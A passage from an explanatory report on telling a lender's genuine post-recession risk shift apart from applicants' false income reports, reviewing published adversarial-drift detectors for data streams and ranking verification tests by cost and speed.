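The first part, 2.0 points, is the genuine change in risk. The second part, 0.2 × 12 = 2.4 points, is the effect of false reports. In an ordinary period that effect would have been only 1.6 points, because the difference in risk between high and low earners was smaller.

The verification sample provides f. For d_false, the lender can use the default rate of people who report a low income, 18%, if it assumes that low earners who lie are as risky as those who don't. Then d_true is (8.4% − 0.2 × 18%) / 0.8 = 6%. The precision of this estimate depends mainly on the number of checks. With 100 checks, f could plausibly be from 12% to 28%, which puts the honest change between 0.7 and 3.1 points. With 1,000 checks, that range narrows to 1.6 to 2.4 points.

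The lender should then correct the inputs before refitting the model. If it refitted first, honest high earners would get a PD of 8.4% instead of 6%. If it checked incomes but didn't refit, it would still underestimate everyone's risk in the recession.

Some applicants may lie only because of the recession, so their defaults could be attributed to either the economy or manipulation. When choosing a remedy, the lender should count them as manipulation, since checks would catch these lies whatever the motive. In a stress test, it should count them as an effect of the recession. If the share of reported high earners who lied about their income rose from 20% to 30% in a downturn, the group's default rate would be 9.6% instead of 8.4%, and a forecast that kept the share at 20% would be 1.2 percentage points too low.

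### Adversarial drift in data streams

Researchers who study data streams (records that arrive continuously) have tried to distinguish attacks from ordinary change automatically. They call change caused by an attacker "adversarial drift". In *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, Sethi and Kantardzic (2018) describe three features of it: only the malicious records change, the change depends on the model in use, and it is intended to make that model fail.

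These marks fit spam and phishing better than lending. In the income example, 88% of the people who lie repay their loans, so they don't form a separate malicious class. They lie to get cheaper credit, and any harm to the model is a side effect. Manipulation in lending still depends on the model, and tests of timing and staggered rules use that dependence.

Sethi and Kantardzic's detector resembles the comparison of stated and verified features. It divides the features into two sets and trains a model on each. One model makes the decisions, so an attacker can learn to fool it by trial and error, while the other stays hidden. If the attacker fools only the visible model, the two models disagree more often, which raises an alarm. The system then obtains true outcomes for a few hundred records and retrains if accuracy has fallen.

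Tests of the new system used simulated attacks on four datasets: artificial data, mouse movements of people and bots, phishing websites and handwritten digits. On the phishing data, a model that was never updated was 68.9% accurate over the whole stream. An older drift detector missed the attack and did no better. The two versions of the new system reached 90.1% and 91.3% while using true outcomes for under 5% of records. This was close to the 93.8% reached by a system that had the true outcome for every record.

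Sethi and Kantardzic drew the legitimate records from the same pool throughout, so the attack was the only drift, and they didn't test whether the detector could distinguish an attack from a real change. A lender would also have to wait a year for the outcomes it needs to confirm an alarm, and would lose some accuracy by hiding useful features. On the phishing data, the weaker of the two models was 92.1% accurate, compared with 96.3% for a model with every feature.

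Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, combined ordinary drift with drift caused by poisoning attacks. They argue that existing detectors can't tell the two apart because these detectors measure only how different the new data are. Their detector is a small neural network that learns to reconstruct recent records and gives less weight to ones that look corrupted. They tested it on six artificial data streams and six real ones from fields such as particle physics, protein structure and network security. In one set of tests they gave false outcomes to between 5% and 25% of records, and in another they inserted up to 100 batches of invented data.

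Accuracy fell less with the new detector than with five others on all 12 streams. The size of the advantage is unclear because Korycki and Krawczyk treat the highest values of their measure as the best, although it is called a loss and should be low for a good detector. A bigger problem for lenders is that the attacker corrupts the data the model learns from, including the outcomes, while an applicant who overstates their income doesn't falsify their repayment record. Korycki and Krawczyk also expect attacks to be occasional and to affect a small share of records, but false incomes could persist for years.

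Bayram and Cordy (2026), in *Feature-Context Consistency*, study a problem closer to the lender's. In networks of accounts, they compare each account's features with the average features of the accounts it deals with. When behaviour changes naturally, an account and its neighbours tend to change together. A fake account has no such history, so its features don't match its neighbours'. The model learns the normal match from accounts with no reports of abuse and scores each new account against it. In one Ethereum example, a typical legitimate account scored 1,046 at first and 952 after 20 steps of simulated drift, while a fake one scored 28.

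Bayram and Cordy tested the method on about 153,000 Ethereum accounts and 11,000 Reddit users. They set the threshold to flag 5% of legitimate accounts. After the simulated drift, the method flagged 6.1% of them on Ethereum and 7.1% on Reddit, while a version that ignored the neighbours flagged between 89% and 100%. With Ethereum accounts from five successive periods in 2017 and 2018, the method never flagged more than 5% of legitimate ones.

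The method is weakest against attackers with connections to legitimate users. When fake accounts linked themselves to the ten best-connected legitimate users, it caught 96.8% of the fakes on Ethereum and 88.2% on Reddit. When a tenth of the accounts it learned from were also fraudulent, the Ethereum rate fell to 39.0%. Most applicants who overstate their income are real people with real employers and bank accounts, so they resemble these well-connected fakes. The method also assumes gradual drift, which a sudden recession would violate.

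Methods that tell attacks from innocent shift in other fields may not work on credit data. *USAD* (2026) reports that its two statistics caught over 99.5% of batches of attacked photographs while wrongly flagging only 1% of batches from a new, unaltered set. But that attack leaves an unnatural pattern across the pixels of each image, whereas a false income of $60,000 looks the same as a true one. On data from internet-connected devices, *Online AutoML* (2026) found that few drift alarms coincided with an attack, and it warns against treating an alarm as proof of one.

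The studies described here did not test any of these detectors on loans. The detectors could help a lender decide which applications to check, but the proof would have to come from those checks.

### Which test to run first

The cheapest tests are also the fastest, although they give the weakest evidence.

| Order | Test | Main cost | Time to an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Timing of the change | Staff time | Days |
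| 2 | Stated against verified features | Small if the lender already has the verified data | Days or weeks |
| 3 | 100 random checks | Obtaining the records | Weeks |
| 4 | Staggered checks or rules | Checks in many branches, and some lost applicants | Months |
| 5 | Repayment by 1,000 checked borrowers | A larger sample | A year or more |

A lender should run the random checks even if the first two tests point to an honest shift, because a recession can hide false reports and applicants can manipulate some verified features. At $20 a check, the sample would cost $2,000, less than the loss on many single loans. If the checks find only record errors, the lender can skip the staggered checks and use loan outcomes and the methods for splitting a performance drop to identify the kind of honest shift. If they find many false reports, staggered checks would show whether verification stops them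 and how many customers it drives away.

The lender would get its answer sooner if it checked a small random sample of applications every month. With 50 checks a month, it would have 600 results from the previous year when its model began to fail, and it could see at once whether false reports had become more common.
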